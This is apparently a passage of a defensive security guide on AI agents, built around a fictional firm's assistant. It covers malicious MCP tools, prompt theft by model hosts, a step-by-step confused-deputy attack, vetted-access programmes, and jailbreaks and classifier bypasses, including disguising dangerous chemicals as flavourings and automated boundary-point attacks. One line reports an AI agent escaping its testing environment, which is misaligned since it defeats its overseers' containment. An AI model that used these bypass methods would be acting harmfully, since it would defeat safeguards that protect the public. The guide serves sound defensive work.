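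If the travel supplier doesn't offer narrow tokens, Tarnbrook's engineers could put a small program of their own, called a *gateway*, between the assistant and the booking system. The gateway would hold the broad token, pass on searches and confirmed purchases, and refuse everything else. It would also become the obvious target for attackers, but Tarnbrook could monitor and repair it, which it can't do with a supplier's server.

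### Tools that are malicious or become so

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools, such as "search fares", to any AI application that supports the standard. Without a shared standard, ten assistants and 20 services might need 200 different connectors. With MCP, each assistant and service needs only its own MCP software, for a total of 30 programs.

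MCP standardises how an application gets a list of tools, how a server describes each tool and its inputs, and how the two exchange requests and results. It also defines an OAuth-based way to authorise access to servers over the internet. The owner must still decide whether a server's maker is trustworthy, how much access to grant and whether to accept an update. Tool descriptions normally go into the model's prompt, so a malicious server can use them to insert instructions.

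Koi, a security firm, found what it believes was the first malicious MCP server in real use. Somebody copied the code of the official MCP server for Postmark, an email-sending service for companies, and published it as a package called postmark-mcp. Versions up to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the package developer's address. The AI assistant still correctly reported that it had sent each message.

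Koi warns that a tool can work harmlessly for months before it becomes malicious. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that this package was published on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version followed two days later.

Koi's estimate of the damage is also rough. Koi assumed that a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643. Download counts can include repeat installations and automated systems, so there may have been far fewer victims. Koi sells a product that screens such packages, and it overstates the problem when it says MCP has no built-in security model. MCP has an authorisation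 method that controls who can connect to a server, but an authorised connection to a malicious server is still dangerous.

Many ordinary controls would not have stopped this attack. The tool needed permission to send email, so least privilege wouldn't have removed that permission. The hidden copies probably went out through Postmark's own service, so a list of approved destinations wouldn't have blocked them either. A company would have been safe if it had *pinned* an earlier version, which means fixing the exact version and refusing automatic updates until someone has reviewed the changes, in this case one new line.

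Pinning delays security fixes as well as attacks, so somebody has to review updates promptly. It also works only for software that runs on the owner's machines. If another company hosts the MCP server, that company can change the code at any time. Tarnbrook could save the tool descriptions it approved and block the connection if they change, but this wouldn't detect a change in what the tool does if its description stayed the same.

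Deleting a malicious tool doesn't end the incident. The developer removed postmark-mcp from the public package site after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept working. Their owners also had to replace any passwords and keys that were in the copied emails.

### Company data in a supplier's hands

A supplier that runs a model has to read the prompts it receives, which can contain confidential text. Many suppliers offer *zero data retention*, a promise not to store prompts after answering them. From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts in practice by sending about two million of them to AI services, each containing a unique web link or fake credential. Since each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, anyone who used it must have obtained that prompt's contents.

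The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from inside three companies that host models. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. In the largest case, the attacker took a couple of hundred fake cloud keys, each sent to one host in a single request, and tested some within hours. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," wrote HD Moore, who led the research. A host's promise to delete prompts after answering them doesn't stop an attacker who copies them on arrival.

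Other prompts reached strangers without a break-in. Some sellers on a marketplace for cheap AI computing turned on logging and kept what customers sent. One routing service forwarded part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. An unnamed Chinese AI developer fetched the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention.

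Some of these findings are stronger than others. A fetched link shows that some program processed the text, but not that anyone stored it. However, somebody posted one link in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent the prompt, so a copy had survived. The test also can't detect a thief who reads a prompt and never uses the secret, so actual copying could be higher.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, removed three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (the addresses it sends requests to). ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the hosts as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, though those three companies have published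 their own disclosures. Together AI reported that an outsider downloaded stored samples of prompts after an AI coding agent exposed a credential.

Tarnbrook can reduce this risk by sending suppliers less data. Its software could remove anything that looks like a password or key before a prompt leaves the company, but this filter won't recognise a confidential bridge design. If Tarnbrook uses a routing service, it can choose the hosts itself instead of accepting the default pool. It could also plant fake credentials in some prompts, as Dragos did, and treat any use of them as an incident. OpenRouter is adopting this test for its own hosts. For the most sensitive work, Tarnbrook could go back to running a model on its own servers.

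### Outages and silent changes

When Salesforce and Google cut off Drift in August 2025, every customer lost the connections, including those whose data had not been stolen. This was the right response, but it turned a supplier's security failure into an outage for its customers.

An agent can make an outage worse by trying to work around it. Suppose Tarnbrook's assistant buys a ticket, and the booking system accepts the payment but fails before confirming it. The assistant receives an error, tries again and buys a second ticket. Engineers can prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each purchase, so the booking system recognises the repeat and ignores it. If the system stays down, the assistant should tell the employee and stop. Switching automatically to another travel site would keep bookings going, but it could also send passport details to a company that nobody at Tarnbrook has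 assessed.

A silent change is harder to notice because the service still works. According to ENTER.CO, Novita disclosed that a routing error had sent some of its customers' requests to MiniMax, a model developer they hadn't chosen, between 28 May and 11 November 2026. Dragos also found a seller that quietly added about 1,000 tokens (several hundred words) to every prompt.

A supplier may also replace the model. Models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection, so a cheaper substitute could make a system much easier to attack while its answers look much the same. Tarnbrook should ask for a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and run the same set of test questions and attacks every week. A sudden change in the results would at least be a reason to investigate.

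### The joint guidance on agents

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US address many of these problems in non-binding guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The US agencies are CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure, and the NSA (2026), which announced the guidance on 30 April.

Its main warning is about privilege. In a hypothetical case, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only on the day it starts work. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

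The agencies therefore want the system to check permissions at every request. They recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, and a separate cryptographic identity for each agent. The owner should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not on it.

For third-party components, they recommend an approved list of tools and versions, with regular checks. They warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to real ones, as in the Postmark case. They also want plain, standardised tool descriptions, because agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive ones.

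The agencies advise organisations to start small, using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. An organisation can then expand an agent's access in stages and reduce it after failures. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives, such as dropping a pointless process instead of automating it.

Read literally, this advice means Tarnbrook shouldn't use its assistant, which reads staff email and spends money. Yet the guidance also recommends that several agents and a person approve "high stakes actions", which agents restricted to low-risk tasks would never take. It doesn't define "low-risk" precisely enough to resolve this conflict. A sensible reading is that organisations should begin with tasks they could easily reverse, and that anything riskier needs much stronger evidence.

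The agencies admit that such evidence is hard to get. They describe current methods for testing agents as only partly realistic and sensitive to small changes in wording, and they consider the field's standards immature. The guidance also doesn't mention MCP by name or suggest contract terms for suppliers. It doesn't rank its dozens of recommendations, so a firm with two security staff would have to decide for itself what to do first.

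### Assessing a supplier and agreeing terms

Before connecting a supplier, Tarnbrook should ask what credentials it will hold, what company data it will store, which other companies will receive that data, and how quickly access can be cut off. It should also ask how the supplier handled its last incident. The answers are useful, but they come from the supplier and go out of date. Salesloft's attackers were in its GitHub account for months, and the three hosts in the Dragos study couldn't have disclosed thefts they didn't know about.

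Some causes would be hard to foresee in any assessment. WorkOS, which provides login services for other companies' software, traced unauthorised access to one of its internal tools to a security researcher whose AI agent had escaped its testing environment (*Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026). Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that two more suppliers to software developers, Northflank and Trigger.dev, disclosed hacks at about the same time.

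An assessment is therefore more useful for deciding how much access to give a supplier than for finding one that will never have a breach. It also has to cover tools that employees connect themselves, as the Vercel case showed. Tarnbrook can set its email system to block new outside apps until an administrator approves them. Employees will find this annoying, and some will use personal accounts instead if approval takes three weeks.

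The contract should state what the supplier may do with Tarnbrook's data, including whether the supplier may train models on the data, how long it may keep the data and which subcontractors may receive it. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or adding a subcontractor.

Incident notices need more detail than suppliers tend to give. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not tell them that tokens had been stolen, according to Krebs on Security (2025). It also indicated at first that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Tarnbrook's contract could require the supplier to send a notice within 24 hours of a suspected breach, listing the credentials that an attacker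 might have reached.

A small customer may be unable to negotiate such terms with a large supplier, but it can still choose a different supplier or connect fewer systems. Even a good contract mostly provides compensation after harm has occurred.

### Separate identities and a tested way to revoke access

Giving each agent its own account keeps the logs clear and makes access easier to revoke. If five of Tarnbrook's agents share one login at the travel supplier, revoking it after a theft would stop all five, and a manager might hesitate to do that at a busy time. If each agent had its own account, Tarnbrook could cut off one and leave the others running.

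Revocation is easy to get wrong, so Tarnbrook should practise it. At a quiet time, an engineer could revoke the assistant's access to the booking system and measure how long the assistant can still use it. She should try both the old access token and the refresh token, because some services accept an access token until it expires, even after the authorisation behind it is revoked. She should also check which other systems break, whether employees can still book by phone, and how long reconnecting takes. The test should also establish whether only one person knows how to revoke access, since that person could be away during an incident.

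## External systems: customers, partners and vetted users

Tarnbrook's assistant became external when the company gave accounts to its clients' project managers. If a manager misuses the assistant, Tarnbrook can trace the requests, close the account and claim damages from the client, so most clients have good reason to use it properly.

But clients' interests differ from Tarnbrook's and from each other's. A client in a dispute over a late bridge would want to read what Tarnbrook's engineers wrote to one another about the delay. Two housebuilders may want the same land, and either would gain from seeing the other's ground survey. When a Tarnbrook employee opens the wrong file, the contents usually stay inside the company, but when a client does, that client's competitor may have lost a secret for good and Tarnbrook has probably broken a contract.

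Accountability also helps only if somebody notices the misuse. If a client gets a rival's prices by asking an ordinary question, the log entry looks like all the others. Tarnbrook should therefore start by removing whatever clients don't need. No client needs staff mailboxes or the travel account, so the clients' version of the assistant shouldn't have those connectors.

### Keeping clients' data apart

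Clients can safely share the model itself. Its parameters don't change when it answers a question, so it carries nothing from one client's conversation into another's. Leaks come from the surrounding software, which stores text and puts some of it into later prompts.

If Tarnbrook trained the model on its clients' conversations, the model might repeat one client's details to another, and no permission check could remove those details from the model's parameters.

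| Part of the system | How it could leak | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It repeats text from a client's data that it learned in training | Never train a shared model on clients' data |
| Documents and search index | A search returns another client's passages | Keep one index per client, or filter every search by client |
| Cache of saved answers | A client gets an answer written for someone else | File each answer under the client's identity as well as the question |
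| Memory of past conversations | Notes from one client's session enter another's prompt | Store notes per client and per user |
| Logs | A support engineer or a log-search tool shows one client another's questions | Label every entry by client and restrict who can search across clients |

A cache can expose one client's data to another, a risk that is easy to overlook because engineers add caches for speed. Suppose one client asks, "When does the concrete pour start?" and the software saves the answer. Another client then asks the same question about a different site and gets the first client's date. This will happen more often if the cache matches questions by meaning instead of exact wording.

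Tarnbrook could give each client a separate database or put everyone's records in one database with a client label on each row. Separate databases are safer, because a query sent to one can't return records from another. But with 40 clients, engineers would have 40 databases to update and back up. A shared database is cheaper, but a programmer who forgets to filter one query by client may expose every client's records. Some databases can apply this filter to every query automatically, which is a sensible compromise.

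Separation doesn't settle what the assistant may say about clients as a group. If a client asks how its accident record compares with the average, and Tarnbrook has only two clients in that line of work, the average reveals the other client's record. For example, a client that had four accidents and learns that the average is six can work out that its competitor had eight.

### How a client talks the assistant into fetching another's record

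An assistant becomes a confused deputy when one client can use its privileges to reach another client's records. Suppose two of Tarnbrook's clients are rival housebuilders, Hollin Homes and Calder Homes. The failure goes like this:

1. Tarnbrook's engineers give the assistant one service account that can read every client's projects, because that is quicker than setting up 40 accounts. They instruct the model to discuss only the user's own projects.
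2. Dana, a project manager at Hollin, logs in with her own password.
3. She writes that she has just taken over project 4471 from a colleague and needs the list of open defects. Project 4471 belongs to Calder.
4. The model can't check her story, which is plausible because people do take over projects. It requests the defect list for project 4471.
5. The project database checks the service account's permissions, which cover everything, and returns the list.
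6. The assistant gives Dana a tidy summary of her competitor's building faults.

Dana didn't need any technical skill or hidden instructions. She might have received the same list by mistyping her own project number.

The fix is a check between steps 4 and 5. A small program receives the model's request for project 4471 and adds Dana's employer, which it takes from her login session. The database then searches only Hollin's projects for 4471 and finds nothing. The assistant should reply that it can't find the project, exactly as it would for a number that doesn't exist, because "access denied" would confirm that the project is real.

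The name of Dana's employer must reach the check without passing through the model. Engineers sometimes make the client's name one of the inputs the model fills in when it uses a tool. The check then compares the project with whatever name the model wrote, and Dana can get the model to write "Calder".

The instruction in step 1 would probably stop many clumsy requests, but Dana can keep rewording hers. Ordinary code compares two identifiers and gives the same result however convincing her story is. Engineers can also test it thoroughly. With 40 clients, there are 1,560 possible pairings of a client with another client's records, and a program could try them all before each release.

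Tarnbrook's own staff need a slightly different check. An engineer who works for both housebuilders is allowed to open both sets of files, so checking her identity won't stop the assistant from putting Calder's defects into a report for Hollin. The software should instead limit each staff session to one client's files.

### The Asana exposure

Bugs in ordinary code can also expose one customer's data to another. Asana, which makes work-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their Asana data from other AI applications. On 4 June, Asana found that the server could show one organisation's data to users at another. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes Asana's notice to customers and points out that no outside attack was involved.

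Nudge Security's *Asana MCP server data exposure incident* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers. The exposed data included tasks, project details, comments and uploaded files, but was limited to what the MCP user had permission to access. If the bug had been present since the server's launch, the exposure lasted about five weeks.

Asana corrected the code and kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June. According to Mashable (2025), Asana told customers about the bug on 16 June, 12 days after finding it, and advised them to check their logs and AI-generated text for data that wasn't theirs. A customer could find out this way whose data it had received, but it could only learn who had received its own data from Asana or from another customer who came forward.

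The exact cause isn't public. Lyons, a reporter at The Register, found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report. Levy, in *Asana’s MCP Bug Wasn’t Unique*, sees the error as part of a wider problem of companies giving agents powerful tools but no identities of their own. That description fits Tarnbrook's service account, but applying it to Asana's mistake is a guess, and Levy was writing for a vendor's blog.

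Customers could have done little to prevent this because the fault was in Asana's software, but they could have limited the damage by connecting an account with access to only a few projects. The case is a reason for companies in Asana's position to test with two invented customers, each with recognisable fake records, and to raise an alarm whenever one customer's records appear in answers to the other.

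### Checking identities and closing accounts

Tarnbrook can see which named account made a request, but someone other than the named user may have made it. A busy site office may share one login. A project manager may leave Hollin for Calder and keep her old password, and Tarnbrook would have no reason to know she had left.

The best remedy is usually to let clients' staff log in through their employer's login system. When Hollin closes her company account, she can't log in to the assistant either. If a small client has no such system, Tarnbrook can ask a known contact to confirm the list of users every month, and let accounts expire when a project ends.

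The contact should also approve new users, because an email that appears to come from Hollin may be fake. A password plus a code sent by text message is safer than a password alone, but a fake login page can collect both. A passkey or physical security key is *phishing-resistant*, which means it works only with the genuine site.

When Tarnbrook closes a client's account, it has to block new logins, end open sessions, cancel the tokens of any program the client connected, and stop scheduled jobs, such as a weekly progress report sent to a private address. It should keep the logs, since it may need them in a dispute.

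Deciding to suspend a user can be harder than carrying out the suspension. If the logs record only "Hollin Homes", Tarnbrook can't cut off one person without cutting off the whole client in the middle of a building project. Even with individual accounts, a sales director may object to suspending someone at the company's largest customer. It would help to agree beforehand that the security team can suspend any single user and discuss it afterwards.

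### One model with different safeguards

Some AI developers now check customers' identities to decide which of a model's abilities they can use. This practice, called *vetted access*, is most common in cybersecurity, where the same skill can repair a system or break into it. In April 2026, OpenAI was putting less emphasis on restricting its models and more on verifying their users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The company planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

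Anthropic's release of 1 September 2026 is the clearest example, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters. Anyone can use Fable. A probe inspects its internal activity during every conversation and sends anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users.

Fable and Mythos 5.1 differ greatly in how useful they are for cyber tasks. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers the requests that Fable's filters flag, so Anthropic considers Fable no more useful than Opus 4.8 for this work. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built a working attack on a part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences.

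OpenAI kept a single name, GPT-6 Astra, and varied the safeguards by account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, set out a plan to offer advanced cyber work first to a small group of testers, then to members of Daybreak Blue, the defensive level of the company's vetting programme. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a stricter model than ordinary users do. The two companies' approaches were therefore much the same, despite the different names.

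Both have since changed their terms. By late November, OpenAI offered reduced refusals on Astra only in Daybreak Red, the level for offensive testing, and was still working to extend them to Blue. It had also released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that Red customers need separate approval to use.

Anthropic, by contrast, widened access. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, as eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of vetted cyber access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model that is also available to vetted users.

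### Who qualifies and what the developers check

The table gives OpenAI's terms as of late November 2026 and Anthropic's as of early December. Anthropic's terms come from its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). *Penetration testing* means breaking into a system with its owner's permission, and an *exploit* is a working attack on a particular flaw.

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Main checks |
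|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking repairs | Identity check; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses only | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Much the same work as Daybreak Blue | Photo ID for individuals, sometimes with a live selfie; business details for organisations |
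| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Much the same work as Daybreak Red | Evidence of past testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | All the Red Team security measures and more, with a joint review by Anthropic and the US government |

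An independent researcher can do more with Anthropic's strongest model than with OpenAI's. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2 with looser safeguards, while OpenAI's Daybreak Blue includes Astra only with the standard ones. But Defense Access doesn't cover exploit development, so Anthropic's programme isn't more permissive overall.

Both companies add controls beyond the initial check. Anthropic stores Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, though some customers are exempt, and people review conversations that its automatic systems flag. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects. For GPT-6 Cyber, it added more frequent check-ins between the model and OpenAI during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

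Both companies also restrict what a vetted customer can offer its own customers. Otherwise, a security firm could build a chatbot on its vetted account, and anyone using it would get the firm's privileges, much as Dana got the service account's. OpenAI bans resale and customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval. Anthropic approves customer-facing services one at a time. It accepts services in which the firm's staff run the model and deliver a finished report, but doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. A firm that skips the approval can lose its access.

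### The arguments over vetting

The main argument for vetting is that uniform safeguards also obstruct the people who repair systems. Many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A filter can't easily tell a criminal who wants to exploit a flaw from an engineer who must prove the flaw is real before her employer will pay to fix it. Vetting provides some of the information needed to tell them apart.

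Vetting may also give defenders a head start. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. It also gives a figure of 948 for the Linux kernel, but what that figure covers is less clear, because The Vanguard USA cites one outlet that counts working exploits and another that counts potential problems with patches. Both figures are OpenAI's own, but finding flaws is the kind of work the programme is meant to encourage.

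Vetting also makes misuse easier to trace. If an attack resembles something the model wrote, the developer may be able to find the conversation, identify the account holder and close the account. This should deter a professional with a reputation to lose, but it will do less to deter someone who used a stolen identity. Tracing also works poorly if the developer doesn't store conversations.

The rules arguably favour large organisations. An established security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single accreditation, while a smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent client reference or report. Individuals can't apply. These requirements make sense for a tool that builds attacks, but they exclude talented researchers who work alone and may admit mediocre testers at big companies.

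Access also depends on location and politics. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The US government can also restrict customers' access. In 2026, export controls made Mythos 5 temporarily unavailable, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after the government approved. A hospital abroad that had built its defences around the model could have lost access to it.

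The checks may also be weaker than they look. Applicants attest to many of the security measures themselves, so an organisation could promise weekly key changes and not make them. AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher's newsletter, describes Claude blocking his work in the morning and Anthropic approving him for vetted access that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme that had only one level. Quick approval helps honest defenders but leaves little time to investigate dishonest applicants.

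The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports a more basic objection from some researchers, who argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders behind attackers, because attackers can download open-weight models and remove the guardrails. This objection is weaker while the vetted models are much better, since withholding them puts attackers at some disadvantage. If open-weight models catch up, the restrictions will mostly inconvenience the people who follow them.

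People outside a vetted group have already gained access to a restricted model at least once. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, to a small group of partners that included Apple and Goldman Sachs. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a few people in a private Discord channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the programme. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's address using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor.

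The group reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks and did not attack anyone with it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The public accounts leave out many technical details, but stricter customer vetting would not have helped, because the weak point was a supplier's environment.

If the reports are right, guessing the model's address worked for the same reason that project number 4471 worked for Dana. Someone with a valid account asked for something outside their permissions, and no effective check compared the request with those permissions. The server that runs the model has to check, at every request, whether that account may use that model, because a physical security key would not have stopped an insider with a genuine login.

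## Public systems: open to anyone

Tarnbrook's assistant became public when the company put it on its website without a login. If a visitor misuses it, Tarnbrook can't close his account or complain to his employer, because he has no account and the company doesn't know who he is. It can block his internet address, but he can switch to another. The address may also belong to a whole office or mobile network, in which case the block shuts out hundreds of innocent people. He can also use a short script to send thousands of messages overnight.

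Most visitors mean no harm, but Tarnbrook doesn't know how old they are, what state they are in or what they will do with an answer. A 12-year-old might ask whether he can climb the scaffolding outside his school. A tenant might ask whether it's safe to sleep under a ceiling with a widening crack. An employee can check a doubtful answer with an engineer, but the tenant may have no other source of advice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits to users under 18 more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. On a website without a login, though, the only clue to a visitor's age may be what he writes.

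### Ordinary web flaws: the McHire exposure

An attacker may not need to fool the model if the website around it is badly built. Many McDonald's restaurants in the US use a site called McHire to screen job applicants. On the site, Paradox.ai's chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' contact details and asks when they can work. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found that they could read other people's applications.

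The researchers logged in to the administration panel with "123456" as both the username and the password, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald’s Job Applications at Risk*. The login belonged to a test account that Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025) describes as abandoned since 2019. They then submitted a test application, and when they slightly changed its identification number, the site gave them somebody else's data.

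Anyone who did the same could read more than 64 million applications, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and chat conversations. The number of people affected is probably lower, because some will have applied more than once. The figure counts exposed applications, not stolen ones. Paradox.ai called the lapse an isolated incident that didn't affect its other customers, but Krebs on Security (2025) reports other recent breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam.

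Dana got a competitor's defect list for much the same reason. No program checked whether her permissions covered the number she asked for. Tarnbrook should apply ordinary remedies by deleting unused accounts, requiring strong logins for administrators, and having a tester request other people's records by changing the numbers in web addresses. Filtering the chatbot's conversations would not have protected McHire's applicants.

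### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is a request designed to get around a model's refusals. The attacker might put a forbidden question inside a story, split it into harmless-looking pieces or ask for the answer in coded language. On a public system, an attacker can keep trying until a request works, then post the wording online for others to use.

A jailbreak on Tarnbrook's website might embarrass the company by producing something obscene under its logo. The developers of the most capable models worry more about detailed help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and they have concentrated their defences there. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A company that rents a well-defended model shouldn't assume that the defences cover the requests it cares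 about.

Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at its work. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions. When they disguised the text using the methods of two known jailbreaks, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who relied on those jailbreaks could get instructions that don't work. But OpenAI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that barely lowered the model's performance. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

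### How classifiers work and what they cost

A *classifier* is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads a conversation and decides whether to block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original pair. One classifier read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written account of what to allow and block. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new examples.

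Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power. The improved version still refused 0.38% of real requests and increased the computing power required by 23%.

Attackers could also exploit the pair because the classifier that checked the answers had no access to the questions. They got the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so the answer looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, replaced the pair with one classifier that checks both sides of the conversation. It needed more compute, so they next put a classifier that needs less in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations.

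In the newest version, the first check is a probe, like the one that screens conversations with Claude Fable 5.1. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it does only a simple calculation on activity the model has already produced while writing its answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

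Anthropic paid people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Serious attacks per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
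| Original pair, rebuilt for this test | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then full classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then full classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

If the original pair added 23% to the cost of running a model, the newest system would add less than 1%. Its refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic and includes justified refusals. At that rate, a website that gets 1,000 questions a day would have one refusal every two days, compared with nearly four a day at the 2025 rate.

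The improvement in security is less certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the newest system has the lowest successful attack rate of any approach the company has tested, but that rate is based on only one success in 198,000 attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per 1,000, which is higher than the original pair's rate. Paid testers may also miss what better-equipped attackers would find. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the paid programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

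### What independent testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has attacked several developers' safeguards. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Human attackers had previously spent more than 3,700 hours on these classifiers and fully succeeded only once. The testers scored answers to harmful questions by the specific technical details they contained. The automated attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and simple changes to the prompts raised it to 68%. The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries. A similar attack on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 cost about $210 and took 800,000 queries.

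Those prices don't include most of the work. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The testers also used accounts that the developers had agreed not to ban.

The number of queries may be a bigger obstacle for a real attacker than the price. At 1,000 messages a day, one account would take nearly two years to send 660,000 queries, but 660 accounts could send them in a day. UK AISI therefore advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because a classifier that judges each conversation separately can't detect someone gradually working out its limits.

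UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but finding one for biological misuse took an expert 40 times as long on one leading model as on another released six months earlier. Protection against cyber misuse has been weaker. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version.

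UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The testers could see the monitoring model's reasoning and its exact rules, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to block each reported attack, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

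GPT-6 Astra's safeguards rely more on the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Classifiers are worth having on a system that could give dangerous help, because they can turn an attacker's ten minutes of work into hours or weeks and discourage the less determined. The system's owner still has to plan for attackers who get through.

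### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its parameters, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This method is called *distillation*. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but using it on someone else's is controversial.

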